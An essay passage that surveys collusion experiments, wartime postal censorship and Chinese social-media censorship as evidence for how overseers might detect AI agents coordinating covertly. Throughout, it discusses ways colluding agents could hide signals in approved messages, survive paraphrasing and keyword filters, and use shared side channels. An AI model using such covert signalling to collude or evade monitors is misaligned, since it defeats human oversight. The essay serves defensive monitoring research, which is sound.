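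The students matched about twice as often as chance even though each saw the list in a different random order, so shuffling the options is only a partial defence. Giving them a list sometimes changed which option stood out. The students most often chose London when they could name any city, but they most often chose Norwich, where their university is, when given a list that included London. A form with five possible answers would limit a code to 2.3 bits per answer, but it might do little to prevent tacit matching.

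Unequal rewards disrupt coordination more. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that people often coordinated on an obvious label when the payoffs were equal. When the payoffs differed even very slightly, the labels lost much of their effect and many attempts to coordinate failed. An overseer could try giving each reviewer a slightly different stake in each finding, but that would only work on agents that care about their own score.

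### Bidders who cannot talk

Colluding in an auction is harder than matching a partner's choice of flower, because each bidder has to give up something the other wants. In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested whether people could collude without talking. They ran 120 markets with students at five universities. In each market, the same two or five bidders competed for two items, A and B, in up to 25 successive auctions. For each auction, every bidder received a new random private value between 1 and 100 for each item. Bidders could raise the bid on either item at any time.

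Suppose one bidder values item A at 38 and item B at 8, while another values A at 36 and B at 29. If they compete, A sells for 36 and B for 8, so the seller receives 44 and the bidders make profits of 2 and 21. They can do better by signalling through their bids. Both start by bidding on A, which each prefers. When its price reaches 8, the second bidder switches to B and gets it for 1, because a profit of 28 on B beats the 27 they could still make on A. If both then stop bidding, the seller receives only 9 and the bidders' profits rise to 30 and 28. They don't need a secret code, since a bid on A simply shows that the bidder wants A. If one of them breaks the arrangement, the other can go back to competing.

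Kwasnica and Sherstyuk classed a market as collusive if its average price was less than half of what separate competitive bidding on each item would produce. In markets with two bidders, 3 of 30 were collusive when both bidders were new to the game, compared with 10 of 18 when both had taken part in one earlier session. No five-bidder market was collusive, even with experienced bidders.

Experience seemed to help most when it came from a market of the same size. Of the 12 pairs in which both people had already played in two-person markets, 7 colluded. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk suggest that people from five-person markets had seen only competition there and kept competing out of habit. For AI agents, the equivalent of experience might be memory that persists between tasks, or training on earlier runs. A test that uses only fresh instances could then miss collusion that would develop later.

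The five-bidder groups did not manage to coordinate on taking turns to buy at the minimum price, although this would have paid them better than competing. The signalling strategy in the example offers five bidders little, since they would compete until only two remained. Because the experiment compared only groups of two and five, it cannot show at what size collusion becomes difficult. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and Gneezy in which two competing firms tended to keep prices up, while three or more came close to full competition. AI agents may not have the same difficulty colluding in larger groups, given that groups of three to eight colluded in Anthropic's pricing game.

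In some markets, a bidder who won both items received a bonus, and the size of that bonus also affected collusion. With a bonus of 50, 5 of 16 inexperienced pairs colluded, and colluding bidders often took turns winning both items to collect it. With a bonus of 101, none of 16 inexperienced pairs colluded, and 9 of the 11 pairs experienced in two-person markets did not collude either. In theory, bidders can also sustain collusion with the larger bonus, so an estimate based only on what is theoretically possible would have overstated the danger.

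These experiments also show two weaknesses of outcome tests. In one market, prices dropped to a collusive level after the fourteenth auction, but the average over the whole session was too high for the market to count as collusive. An overseer who looks only at long-run averages could also miss collusion that starts late. The experimenters could calculate the competitive price because they had assigned the bidders' values. A real auctioneer doesn't know those values, so they can't easily tell whether low bids come from collusion or from weak demand for the items.

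Talking makes collusion much easier. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001) note in *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* that bidders colluded in all ten sessions of an experiment Kwasnica published in 2000, in which they could talk before submitting sealed bids. The comparison with bidders who could not talk is loose, because the type of auction also differed.

### Sellers who choose from a menu of messages

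An overseer who cannot ban communication altogether could still limit what the parties can say. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) studied this with a game in which players can sustain collusion if they share an understanding that cheating will bring punishment. Some players could chat freely beforehand, while others could only send messages from a limited set.

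Cooper and Kühn (2009) reported in a draft of the same paper that even minimal communication increased collusion at first. But when players could not send conditional messages, of the form "if you do this, I will do that", collusion then quickly collapsed. With free chat, collusion declined at first and then recovered. An overseer who ran only a short trial could easily have missed the benefit of restricting messages.

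The content of the messages helps explain the difference. Credible threats to punish cheating increased collusion the most, and promises to collude also helped. When players had a limited set of messages that allowed threats of punishment, they still made no credible threats. Letting them exchange limited messages for more rounds did not increase collusion, according to Cooper and Kühn's *Communication and Cooperation*. So what people could say mattered more than how often they could say it, which is a reason to prefer a fixed review form to a cap on the number of posts.

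This advantage may be smaller with AI agents that all want the same outcome, since they would need threats less. Agents could also give an approved message a second meaning, much as the players in the embodied communication game did with their footsteps. A monitor that only checked messages against the approved list would miss the second meaning.

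## Wartime censorship of letters and telegrams

Unlike the players in those experiments, spies who wrote coded letters during the two world wars had to hide their meaning from censors, and they risked prison or a firing squad if they failed. In the First World War, Britain gradually extended censorship to almost all mail entering or leaving the country. In the Second, Britain and the United States each employed thousands of people to read letters and telegrams. These censors also reworded messages, banned some kinds and sent puzzling ones to specialists, so their records cover several methods that an overseer of AI agents might try.

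### Reading a million letters a day

*Censorship* (Irving, 2024) describes how British examiners checked a sample of the post during the Second World War. An examiner received letters in bundles of twelve, checked each address, opened the envelope, looked for hidden writing and read the text. The examiner sent harmless letters on and passed anything with security or intelligence value to a duty assistant censor, who decided whether cutting out a passage would make the letter safe. In serious cases the censor could "condemn" the letter or pass it to the security services.

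British censors stamped the letters they examined and returned any they refused to deliver to the sender, with a slip giving the reason. American censors usually did the same, according to Postalcensorship's *Censored and Military Postal History* (2004). The slips let innocent writers correct their mistakes, but a patient evader could also use them to learn what the censors would reject.

In the US, more than a million letters a day passed through the censorship stations, which needed more than 10,000 staff at their peak (McDaniel, *The war on words*, 1972). The share that censors opened was still secret in 1972, but we can estimate an upper limit. *Civil Censorship* (1965), a later manual from the Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force, assumes that an examiner can process 80 personal letters in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, 10,000 people could read at most 800,000 letters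 a day, even if none of them sorted mail, tested for secret ink or supervised anyone. Censors almost certainly left a good deal of the mail unread.

Watch lists helped the censors choose which mail to examine. The British list had 1,681 names in April 1941, and McDaniel puts the American one at between 75,000 and 100,000. Under the 1965 manual, clerks sorted the mail alphabetically by addressee and checked it against the list, then did the same by sender. A watch list works against new codes because it depends on who is writing, not on what they write, but it fails when the writer uses a name and address that nobody suspects.

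In February 1942, American censors opened a letter from New York to Bilbao, Spain. The address was suspicious, so experts examined the letter and found a message in secret ink. The censors then watched for more letters from the same writer, who used two false names. The FBI compared the handwriting with baggage declarations by passengers from Portugal and matched it to that of Ernest Lehmitz, who ran a boarding house for sailors on Staten Island. He was sentenced to 30 years in prison.

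Sometimes an ordinary reader noticed something wrong with the text. One letter told a Swedish firm to dip a shipment of steel drills in acid, and a postal censor thought this was too harsh a treatment for steel. The drills were hollow and held smuggled diamonds behind bronze plugs that the acid would dissolve. To notice the problem, a censor had to know something about drills. The 1965 manual accordingly recommends separate units for trade, finance and food, with staff who know those fields. This is a form of diverse monitoring, although every unit still depends on someone reading the text.

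Officers censored the letters that American soldiers in their own units sent home, and intelligence staff then re-read a percentage of them, as Ann Pfau explains in a chapter of Lera's *The Winton M. Blount Postal History Symposia* (2010). The second reading could catch what a busy or lenient officer had let through.

The manual also called for stations to send "controlled" letters through their own examiners to check whether censorship was delaying the mail. Including coded letters would have measured how many codes the examiners missed, at least among the kinds the testers could think of. An overseer of AI agents can run this test with little effort, and it would provide a miss rate, which is the largest gap in the wartime evidence.

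### Rewording telegrams

Telegrams were easier to reword than letters because the recipient never saw the sender's original. British censors passed most telegrams and reworded those they considered a minor risk. Under American rules of February 1942, a censor could pass, delay, paraphrase, suppress or cancel a message, delete part of it, return it for correction, or refer it to the chief cable censor. Paraphrasing was thus a mild, routine measure. Censors applied it only to some telegrams, so a code based on word choice would have survived in the rest.

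The best-known story about the practice concerns a First World War cable from Sweden to New York that read "Father is dead". A British censor changed "dead" to "deceased". The same censor soon saw a reply from New York: "Is father dead or deceased?"

Futility Closet's *Followup* quotes the story from the magazine *American Printer* of 5 June 1917. That date is close to the supposed event, but the passage gives no names, no date for the cable and no official record, and it mentions no arrest or decoded message. At least one later retelling by computer scientists moves the incident to the US in the Second World War. The story reads like a joke, and I would not count it as evidence that paraphrasing ever exposed a spy.

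It does illustrate how that could happen. If the two words had different secret meanings, the censor's change destroyed the message, and the recipient could recover it only by asking about a distinction that would not matter to an ordinary bereaved relative. A censor who also paraphrased the reply might have changed it to "Is father dead?" and removed the clue. Rewording is therefore more useful when the monitor keeps the original of every message and reads the responses. In a team of AI agents, a monitor could look for agents that ask for a message to be repeated verbatim, or that question a choice of words when the meaning is already clear. If the conspirators know about the rewording, this would catch only the careless ones, because the others could repeat each signal in several messages and never need to ask.

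A less famous but much better documented case dates from late 1944, when a telegram from London to Basel, Switzerland, aroused suspicion because it seemed to contain a coded message about a German town behind Allied lines. Irving, citing a document of 8 December 1944 in Britain's National Archives, reports that a censor had created the apparent code by rewording the telegram and accidentally arranging its vowels in a mathematical pattern.

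Anyone who searches innocent text for enough patterns will find some by chance. If an analyst runs 100 independent tests, each with a 1 percent chance of flagging an innocent message, about 63 percent of innocent messages will fail at least one. Rewording messages adds to this problem because the paraphraser has verbal habits too, and a second monitor with no record of the rewording will attribute them to the sender. More monitors can therefore produce more false alarms if they do not share records. For AI messages, the remedy is to give each monitor both the original and the reworded version, and mark which one the agent wrote.

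The 1965 manual partly addresses this with passmarks, letter symbols that a censor adds to a cable to show that censorship has already dealt with it. It also warns censors to hide the original word count in a cable's preamble, because the recipient could have used it to detect that the text had been shortened. (The count would not have revealed that change, since "dead" and "deceased" are one word each.) The manual's list of actions includes deletion, delay and rerouting, but not paraphrasing. The manual gives no reason for this, so we can't tell whether paraphrasing had failed or had just become too much trouble.

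### Messages that nobody could reword

A censor can replace "dead" with "deceased" without harming an honest sender, but changing a move in a postal chess game ruins the game. A player in the middle of a game often has about 30 legal moves, so a move can carry nearly five bits, and a censor can't easily tell a coded move from a bad one. American censors stopped such messages altogether. McDaniel reports bans on international chess games, students' grades, letters with knitting instructions and small children's scrawls. The official report of 1945, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Censorship is essential in wartime, and we are at war*, confirms the ban on chess, "for the symbols might or might not be entirely innocent". Popular lists often add crossword puzzles, but McDaniel's doesn't, so that ban is less certain.

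On 31 August 1943, the American and British censorship offices announced that they would stop telegraphed flower orders between the US and Europe. A customer could have used the type, number and colour of the flowers as a code. If a florist offered ten types in four colours, in any quantity from one to twelve, an order could carry almost nine bits of information. Senders also needed special permission for standard holiday greetings, and had to give their full names. When an American censor queried a cable from London signed only "George", the reply identified the sender as George Rex of Buckingham Palace.

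Even some broadcasts and newspaper notices seemed risky. According to PBS's *Reporting America at War*, a voluntary code for the press and broadcasters limited song dedications on the radio and advertisements for lost dogs. A spy could hear a song or read a newspaper without receiving any mail, so a mail watch list would not have helped.

The US could not ban everything its censors couldn't read. Businesses relied on commercial codes, which shortened telegrams by replacing phrases with code words, and the Office of Censorship allowed nine of them. The sender had to name the code at the start of the message so that the censor could look up the words. Some banks and other firms could also include "test words", usually at the beginning or end of a message, to prove it was genuine. The warden in Simmons's puzzle makes much the same concession when he lets the prisoners authenticate their letters.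 A dishonest bank clerk might have been able to exploit the test words, though I know of no case where one did.

These restrictions required no codebreaking skill, but they mostly affected innocent people. The ban on secret ink was especially troublesome because many American boys wrote to their friends in fruit juice or vinegar. Censors could not tell the boys' club messages from a spy's, so every case needed an investigation, and FBI agents had to explain the law to parents. The information that censors collected also caused harm. In 1944 a newspaper columnist and a congressman publicly quoted private letters between Vivien Kellems, an American industrialist who opposed the government's tax policy, and a German citizen in Argentina. A Senate committee never established who had leaked them. McDaniel also reports that Byron Price, the head of the Office of Censorship, once found stacks of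 intercepted correspondence in unlocked storerooms at the State Department.

Some people avoided the post. One woman tried to bring a letter into the US in a basket of flowers and paid a $40 fine. Others hid letters in their shoes. The 1965 manual warns that severe restrictions, if kept up for long, would lead people to develop clandestine channels outside the censors' control. The censors would then also lose the intelligence they got from ordinary mail. The manual nevertheless allows commanders in occupied areas to limit family letters to one standard form a month, with 25 freely chosen words. Even within that limit, a writer with a choice of four natural words at each place could send 50 bits of hidden information a month.

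### The doll letters

Velvalee Dickinson sold dolls to wealthy collectors from a shop in New York. In the first half of 1942 she wrote five letters to an address in Buenos Aires, forging her customers' signatures. The letters were about dolls that needed repair, and the dolls stood for American warships. One letter mentioned a Mr. Shaw who had been ill but would soon be back at work. She wrote it shortly after it became known that the destroyer *Shaw*, which had lost its bow at Pearl Harbor, would soon rejoin the fleet. Paraphrasing the letters would not have defeated this code, because a damaged doll meant a damaged ship however the sentence was worded.

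Accounts differ on what first exposed the letters. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, censors stopped one letter because of its odd contents and brought it to the bureau's attention in February 1942. The other four were returned from Buenos Aires, marked "Address Unknown", to the women whose names Dickinson had used. The women told the FBI that they had never written the letters.

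In McDaniel's account, a Seattle woman took a returned letter to the FBI in January 1942 and an Ohio woman received another before the Office of Censorship checked the mail going to the address on them. ScienceBlogs' *The doll spy Velvalee Dickinson* likewise says the censors suspected nothing until letters were returned. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* combines the two explanations, describing a letter that censors intercepted and that was also undeliverable.

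I don't think the published accounts settle the matter. McDaniel drew on the Office of Censorship's report and a book by one of its former officials, and neither the office nor the official had an obvious reason to play down the censors' role. But his date is doubtful, since a letter written in January would have had to travel to Argentina and back within the month. The FBI's *The Case of the Treasonous Dolls* (2004) dates the Seattle woman's visit to 20 May. It also describes all five letters as returned to sender, which is hard to reconcile with the bureau's fuller account.

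Even on the account most favorable to the censors, four of the five letters left the country. One of the four dated from May, three months after the FBI had received the first letter, and was addressed to the same person. Either the watch list failed or investigators deliberately let the letter through. The wrong address stopped the messages, and the FBI never learned why Dickinson had used it.

The contents of the letters helped the FBI's cryptographers work out the code, but other evidence identified the writer. One of the women suspected Dickinson because the two had fallen out over a late payment for some dolls. Investigators found that the Dickinsons had been in each city when a letter was posted there, and that four of the letters were typed on machines available to guests at their hotels. They also traced $100 bills Dickinson had to Japanese officials. An overseer of AI agents would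 find similar evidence in logs of which agent was running, what it had access to and which account it used.

Dickinson pleaded guilty to evading censorship, and prosecutors dropped the espionage charges in return. She received the maximum sentence of ten years and a $10,000 fine. McDaniel thinks a more serious charge would have been harder to prove. If a rule bans disguising messages, an overseer can enforce it without proving what a message meant.

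### What the censors' files leave out

Totals for the coded letters that censors discovered are hard to find. The US National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* lists 4,340 rolls of film of intercepted messages but only four rolls of reports on suspicious ones. This ratio, about one roll in a thousand, suggests that suspected codes were a tiny part of the work. But censors also intercepted letters for their economic and political content, and we can't tell from a roll of film how many spies wrote the letters on it. Most of the office's records were still closed under presidential order or other restrictions when McDaniel did his research.

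Some suspected codes were not the work of spies. British censors compiled a file of codes they had encountered during the war. *Document of the Week* (Hall, 2025) reproduces an innocuous letter from this file that a Spanish convent in Lisbon sent to a convent in Britain. The letter replaces words with drawings of things whose Spanish names sound similar. For example, a drawing of a wound (*herida*) between the letters K and S stands for *queridas*, "dear".

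The Office of Censorship called its protection of merchant ships "wholly successful" because nobody had reported the loss of a ship through an intercepted communication. McDaniel notes that the office worded this claim carefully. When a submarine sank a ship, investigators would rarely have known whether a coded cable had revealed its route, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that no such cable got through.

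Codes that got past a censor are more likely to appear in the recipients' records than in the censor's. *War Letters* (Hanna, 2014) finds that soldiers in the First World War often got round the censors and sent home frank descriptions of combat. We know this from the letters themselves. For espionage, the equivalent records would be the enemy intelligence service's files. An overseer of AI agents has an advantage because one company usually holds both the sender's and the receiver's records.

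### Prisoners who wrote, blinked and tapped

Prisoners of war provide some of this missing evidence, because their own side wanted to preserve the messages they got through. A British manual for censors includes several letters with hidden messages, apparently from British prisoners in Germany, and ScienceBlogs reproduces three. One has tiny dots under certain letters. Another, from 1918, marks words that together describe hunger and bad treatment in the camp. In the third, the strokes of the letter *t* imitate the positions of signal flags and spell "troops". If the letters are genuine, they presumably got past German censors. But the manual gives no background on them, and the blogger was unsure whether the manual's compilers had invented them.

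All three methods depend on the physical page. A clerk who retyped the letters would have removed the dots and pen strokes even without noticing them, though anyone who read the originals might have learned more. Retyping would not have removed a code like Dickinson's.

In 1966, North Vietnam made Jeremiah Denton, a captured American officer, take part in a televised press conference. While he spoke, he blinked "TORTURE" in Morse code. According to English Gratis, this gave US naval intelligence its first confirmation that American prisoners were being tortured. Denton's captors controlled the event and could hear every word, but they weren't checking his blinks for a message. The broadcast also gave him an audience he could not otherwise have reached. Releasing only a transcript would have been safer for his captors but much less useful as propaganda.

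Inside the prisons, American captives used the tap code. Guards kept many of them in separate cells and punished them for talking, so they tapped messages on the walls between neighbouring cells. The prisoners arranged the alphabet in a grid of five rows and five columns, with C standing in for K, and tapped first the row and then the column of each letter. A letter would take six taps on average if every position were equally common, which is slow, but the prisoners had months to communicate.

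Carlyle Harris, an air force pilot, had heard about the code from an instructor during survival training, and he taught it to his cellmates in 1965. One person who remembered the code was enough to introduce it. When the guards split up the group, the code spread further because the cellmates taught it to their new neighbours.

The guards had restricted speech and sight but left a physical connection between cells, much as OpenAI ran its agents separately but let them use the same package store. To close that channel, the guards would have had to leave an empty cell between every two prisoners. Even then, a prisoner sweeping the yard could tap out letters with the strokes of his broom.

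## Keyword filters and human censors on Chinese social media

In 2012, users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, wrote about 100 million posts a day. The company had to censor them to satisfy the government, and a post could reach thousands of people before any employee had read it. Weibo therefore combined software that searched for banned words with human censors who searched for, read and deleted posts. Outsiders could submit posts and time their disappearance to the minute, which gave them measurements that are missing from the files of wartime censors.

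Many users got round the filters by replacing a sensitive word with another that readers would recognise. In Chinese internet slang, censoring is called "harmonising" (*héxié*), which sounds almost the same as the word for "river crab", so people complained about river crabs, using a code that huge numbers of strangers share.

### How a post disappeared

Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, followed about 3,500 Weibo users whose posts were often censored. They checked each user's page once a minute from 20 July to 8 September 2012 and collected 2.38 million posts. When a post vanished, they requested it from Weibo by its number. They counted it as censored if Weibo returned the error "permission denied", which users apparently could not cause themselves. By this test, Weibo had censored 4.5 percent of the posts. The true figure was probably higher, because censored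 posts sometimes returned the same error as posts that users had deleted.

The researchers also submitted sensitive words themselves and found three automatic responses. Weibo refused some posts with a notice. It held others for a manual check, blaming the delay on "server data synchronization", and one of these took more than five hours to appear. It also accepted some posts but showed them only to their authors without telling them, whereas wartime letter writers got a slip giving the reason.

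Human censors then deleted forbidden posts that the keyword filters had missed. Almost 30 percent of deletions came within half an hour and about 90 percent within a day, but some came more than a month later. When censors found a forbidden post, they usually removed other users' reposts of it within minutes.

Censors also searched old posts for newly discovered words. Some users wrote "Celestial Empire", a mocking name for China, with a lookalike character made up of the two characters for "bastard". On 22 August, 14 posts containing this spelling disappeared within several minutes of each other, although some were weeks old. Zhu and colleagues think a censor had just noticed the term. Once a censor identifies a code word, they can search for everyone who used it earlier. An overseer of AI agents who keeps full logs can do the same with very little effort.

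Besides deleting posts, Weibo closed more than 300 of the 3,500 accounts in the study in about two months. It also deleted posts sooner when they came from users with many deletions, perhaps because censors watched those users more closely. Zhu and colleagues could not rule out that something else these users had in common explained the difference.

The censors responded fastest to subjects that were popular across Weibo. They began deleting posts heavily within an hour for a sex scandal, but took 22 days for a story about corpse-processing plants in Dalian. Zhu and colleagues infer that a new euphemism used between two friends was a low priority until it spread. This limits how far the Weibo evidence applies to AI agents, because a code they used to trade approvals would need only a handful of users.

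### What the keyword filter added

Zhu and colleagues estimated that if each censor read 50 posts a minute, Weibo would need 4,200 of them, working in three shifts, to read everything. They concluded that software must do much of the work. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) set up their own social media site in China, which they never opened to the public, and asked the software supplier's support staff how to censor it. The supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

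They then submitted 1,200 posts to 100 Chinese sites, including Weibo, between April and July 2013. Some posts were about events with the potential for collective action, such as a village protest over land, and others were about ordinary political news. Within each subject, half the posts supported the government and half criticised it. The researchers used the same keywords in the posts they compared, so that any difference in treatment would come from the subject or the opinion.

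Automated review held back 40 percent of the posts, and 63 percent of those never appeared. But the filters were poor at finding the posts censors wanted to remove. Sites ultimately censored posts about collective action 20 to 40 percentage points more often than posts about other news, whichever side the author took. Human readers accounted for almost all of that difference. Automated review contributed only about 0.3 points, and the true figure could well be zero.

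The filters even held slightly more posts that supported the government than posts that criticised it. Posts praising a new anti-corruption policy, for example, used the word "corruption" more often than posts criticising the policy. Government-run sites relied on automated review the most. According to King and colleagues, this is because staff at those sites could lose their jobs over one dangerous post, while private sites wanted to publish quickly and attract users.

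The keyword filter and the human readers differed about as much as two monitors can, yet in this experiment the filter contributed almost nothing to the decision that mattered, even though the writers had not disguised their words. An overseer who combines several monitors should therefore measure what each one catches that the others miss.

King and colleagues also describe how censors can find forbidden subjects without decoding individual posts. In their account, censors look for a burst of posts on one subject and identify the event behind it. If the event could bring people onto the streets, the censors remove all posts about it, including those that praise the government. An overseer of AI agents could similarly investigate a sudden rise in messages or approvals before knowing what any of them meant.

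### Substitutes that came before the censors

In *Tweeting Under Pressure*, Chen, Zhang and Wilson (2013) studied how substitute words spread. They tracked 280,250 active Weibo users for 44 days in spring 2013 and collected 36.5 million posts and about 800 million comments. They picked out 37 trending topics and found newly invented substitutes in 11 of them, with up to five in a single topic.

Between 63 and 97 percent of posts and comments in the two most heavily censored topics contained a substitute, depending on the group of users. Weibo censored 82 percent of posts about a local official whom users mocked for wearing an expensive watch after an earthquake, and 36 percent of posts about a taxi driver who claimed to have met President Xi Jinping.

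People used the substitutes from the start of both discussions, before there was any sign of censorship. In the taxi topic, the driver's name and its substitute were equally common at first. Use of the substitute rose sharply ten hours after Weibo began to censor posts with the name. That delay comes from one topic, and Chen and colleagues warn that something else may have caused the jump. The early start is better supported, so an overseer can't assume that evasion will begin only after a new filter goes live.

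Counting substitutes overstates how many people were hiding from the censors. Some substitutes were hardly codes, such as "Beijing taxi driver" for the driver's name, which someone might write without meaning to evade anything. In other topics, where Weibo censored very little, people used substitutes as jokes.

Only about 9 percent of users wrote both the original word and a substitute, and most kept to whichever they had used first. The shift to substitutes came from newcomers, who mostly chose them over the original words. In heavily censored topics, 44 percent of comments used a substitute even when the post above used the plain word, which showed other readers what the substitute meant without anyone having to circulate a list of definitions.

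People could also talk in the comments. Chen and colleagues collected about 18 million comments a day, compared with 830,000 posts, and found none that Weibo had censored for their politics. If Weibo deleted a post, however, the comments under it disappeared too. The crawler may have missed up to half of the censored posts by celebrities and 20 to 40 percent of those by other users, but the large number of comments makes the results more reliable.

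### The experiment with 608 posts

In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) directly tested whether a substitute keeps a post online longer than the plain word would, which observing users can't show. They took 608 posts that Weibo had previously censored. Since Weibo's lists of banned words were secret, they inferred the words from the language of censored posts and from popular searches on a site that archives such posts. A program then replaced each inferred word with characters that sounded like it, chosen at random from 20 candidates so that censors could not block the substitutes by adding one new word to their list.

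The researchers used 12 new accounts to post both versions of every message, then checked every minute for 48 hours whether other users could still see them.

| Result | Original wording | Altered wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to other users | 552 | 576 |
| Weibo removed the post but left the account active | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared when Weibo blocked or froze the account | 195 | 62 |
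| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |
| Average time online if Weibo removed only the post | 1.3 hours | 3.94 hours |

About 41 percent of the visible posts in each version were gone after two days. Among the posts that Weibo removed individually, the altered ones had stayed up about three times as long as the originals. But this comparison includes only 31 of the 226 originals that disappeared, and those 31 may not be typical. The other 195 went down with their accounts. Removal times also varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to how long any particular post would last.

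The experiment is also weaker evidence about keyword filters than it seems, because Weibo refused only 7 of the originals and 10 of the altered versions at the moment of posting. The altered posts probably stayed up longer because of their effect on later searches or on human readers. It is also unclear whether altering a post made it more likely to appear at all. The paper gives the number of altered posts that never became visible as both 32 and 46, and only 32 is significantly different from the figure of 56 for the originals.

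Weibo left most of the posts alone in both versions. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues point out that many of the posts were about old events and that the new accounts had no followers. Posts about more recent events were more likely to disappear, so the censors would probably have been stricter with current news from a popular account.

The researchers tested whether readers could still understand the altered posts by showing each one to three native speakers from a group of 22. For 605 of the 608 posts, most of the readers reported no difficulty. The task was easier because they knew in advance that sound-alikes had replaced some words. Even so, they guessed all the original words in 30 percent of readings and at least half of them in 60 percent. Readers can follow a political complaint without recovering every word, but a code that depends on one exact word would often fail.

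### The price of catching up

Banning every sound-alike of a censored word would also block many unrelated posts on Weibo, because many Mandarin characters share a sound. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues counted 12,166 characters in use on the site but only 419 syllables, ignoring tone, or about 29 characters per syllable. Their program generated 8,400 substitutes for 422 banned words. After searching 11.7 million ordinary posts for these substitutes, they estimated that banning them would block about 47,000 unrelated posts a day for each banned word. The total for all 422 words would be nearly 20 million posts a day, or 20 percent of the site's traffic.

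The alternative was to have people read the matching posts. At 50 posts a minute, or one every 1.2 seconds, a single banned word would require more than 15 extra hours of work a day. All 422 words would require about 6,600 hours a day, or more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. Zhu and colleagues expected people reading that fast to make many mistakes.

These estimates are rough. They count a post more than once if it matches substitutes for several banned words, which makes the total too high. But the published procedure also averages the matches for each word's 20 substitutes instead of adding them up, which makes the total too low. The problem is also worse in Chinese than in a language with fewer homophones.

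Weibo's later checks removed as large a share of the altered posts as of the originals, but took about two hours and forty minutes longer on average to remove the altered ones. This supports using monitors of different kinds, provided the overseer has enough labour and can tolerate the delay. A few hours' delay matters little to censors who want to stop a crowd from gathering next week, but an overseer of AI agents may have only seconds, since a one-bit signal can settle an approval. At the average rate on OpenAI's message board, agents would produce more than 2,000 messages and files in the four hours that a typical altered post stayed up.

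Overseers of AI agents should therefore try to finish the slower checks before a message can do harm. They could hold every message, as Weibo held some posts, but this would also delay honest agents. Delivering messages at once and delaying only decisions that are hard to reverse, such as accepting a finding, would often waste less time. If a monitor later discovers a code, overseers can search the logs for it and reopen any approvals it influenced.

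### Noticing a substitute and knowing what it means

A program that understood substitute words would reduce the work of human reviewers. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Be Appropriate and Funny*, tested such a program on nicknames for public figures, some invented by people and others generated by software. People had nicknamed the politician Zhou Yongkang, whose name shares a character with a well-known noodle brand, "Instant Noodles". A reader can work this out from general knowledge, without agreeing on a code beforehand.

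The program had to notice that a word was a nickname and then identify the person. It noticed human-made nicknames more often, probably because the researchers had trained its detection step on human examples. But it was better at matching machine-made nicknames to the right person, because the human-made ones were less direct. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues mention only the first result when they write that software discovers human-made substitutes more easily.

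The two results have different uses. An overseer who notices something odd in a message can block it, reword it or ask the sender to explain it, but has to know what the word meant to prove collusion. The first result also suggests that a detector trained on codes people have used may miss codes that AI agents invent.

An odd word is weak evidence of evasion. Zhang and colleagues sorted 548 nicknames by purpose and found that only 6.6 percent served purely to avoid censorship. Another 26 percent were invented for humour or vividness and 16 percent to express strong feelings, while the rest had mixed or other purposes. Native speakers did not always understand the nicknames. When nine were tested on whom nicknames referred to, they scored 76 percent on those invented by people and 67 percent on machine-made ones.

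### What users believe works

In *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked Weibo users which tactics for evading censorship they thought worked best. Across 526 complete responses, users rated satire, acronyms and homophones as the most effective. The sample was far from typical, since 80 percent were women and 70 percent were aged 18 to 24. Censorship also disrupted the survey. A Chinese survey company took it down, and Weibo suspended the accounts of two researchers who had shared it.

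Users have poor evidence about which evasion methods work. In the 2015 experiment, 59 percent of the visible posts with the original wording were still up after 48 hours. A user who had written one of those posts with homophones instead would probably have credited the homophones for its survival. Weibo can also hide a post from everyone except its author, who may then believe it got past the censors.

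People also find it hard to predict what censors will remove. In *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020) showed 37 people a total of 800 posts, half of which Weibo had censored. The participants expected censorship of 24 percent of the censored posts and 16 percent of the others. A classifier trained on linguistic features did significantly better. Every post contained a sensitive keyword, so the participants couldn't identify the censored ones by looking for forbidden words. Weibo later censored only 2.3 percent of the about 41,000 visible posts with such keywords that were collected for the study in late 2018.

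Of the three tactics that users rated highest, the 2015 experiment tested only homophones, which delayed censorship but did not make posts more likely to survive. Ng and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Lee claims that satire delays censorship and often avoids it. Survey respondents also mentioned turning text into pictures. In 2012, however, posts with pictures lasted about a third less time than other posts before Weibo deleted them. Those pictures served many purposes besides hiding text, so this is weak evidence against the tactic.

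The survey is more informative about self-censorship. About 90 percent of respondents had censored themselves, and 84 percent agreed that doing so made them less willing to speak. Their motives included avoiding suspension (61 percent) and avoiding a police summons (48 percent). Filters and deletions were therefore only part of what kept forbidden posts off Weibo. Self-censorship doesn't show up in a count of deleted posts, and it may not carry over to AI agents, which might not fear punishment as people do.

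### What has changed since

On 13 July 2022, Weibo announced a campaign against people who used homophones, variant characters and deliberate typos to spread "bad information". The campaign targeted the disguise as well as the content, like the wartime rule under which Velvalee Dickinson was imprisoned. But censors would still have to find the disguised words and tell them apart from jokes and accidental misspellings.

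Some more recent work measures personal abuse, which may attract a different response from political speech. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examines online communities for otome games, a type of romance game. Nearly 40 percent of the abusive expressions it found on Weibo were disguised. Slang and memes made up 26 percent of all abusive expressions, and abbreviations about 7 percent. Homophones and lookalike characters together made up only 5 percent, so a filter that caught every homophone would still miss most of the disguises. The paper puts the miss rate for abuse on Weibo at 19.8 percent and proposes translating known disguises back into plain words before running a classifier on the post.

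Disguised abuse also drew more replies, averaging 27 comments per post compared with 8 for direct abuse. Perhaps the disguise kept those posts up longer, or wittier insults attract more attention. If an overseer judges a monitor by the share of messages it catches, missing a few widely read ones will barely affect the score.

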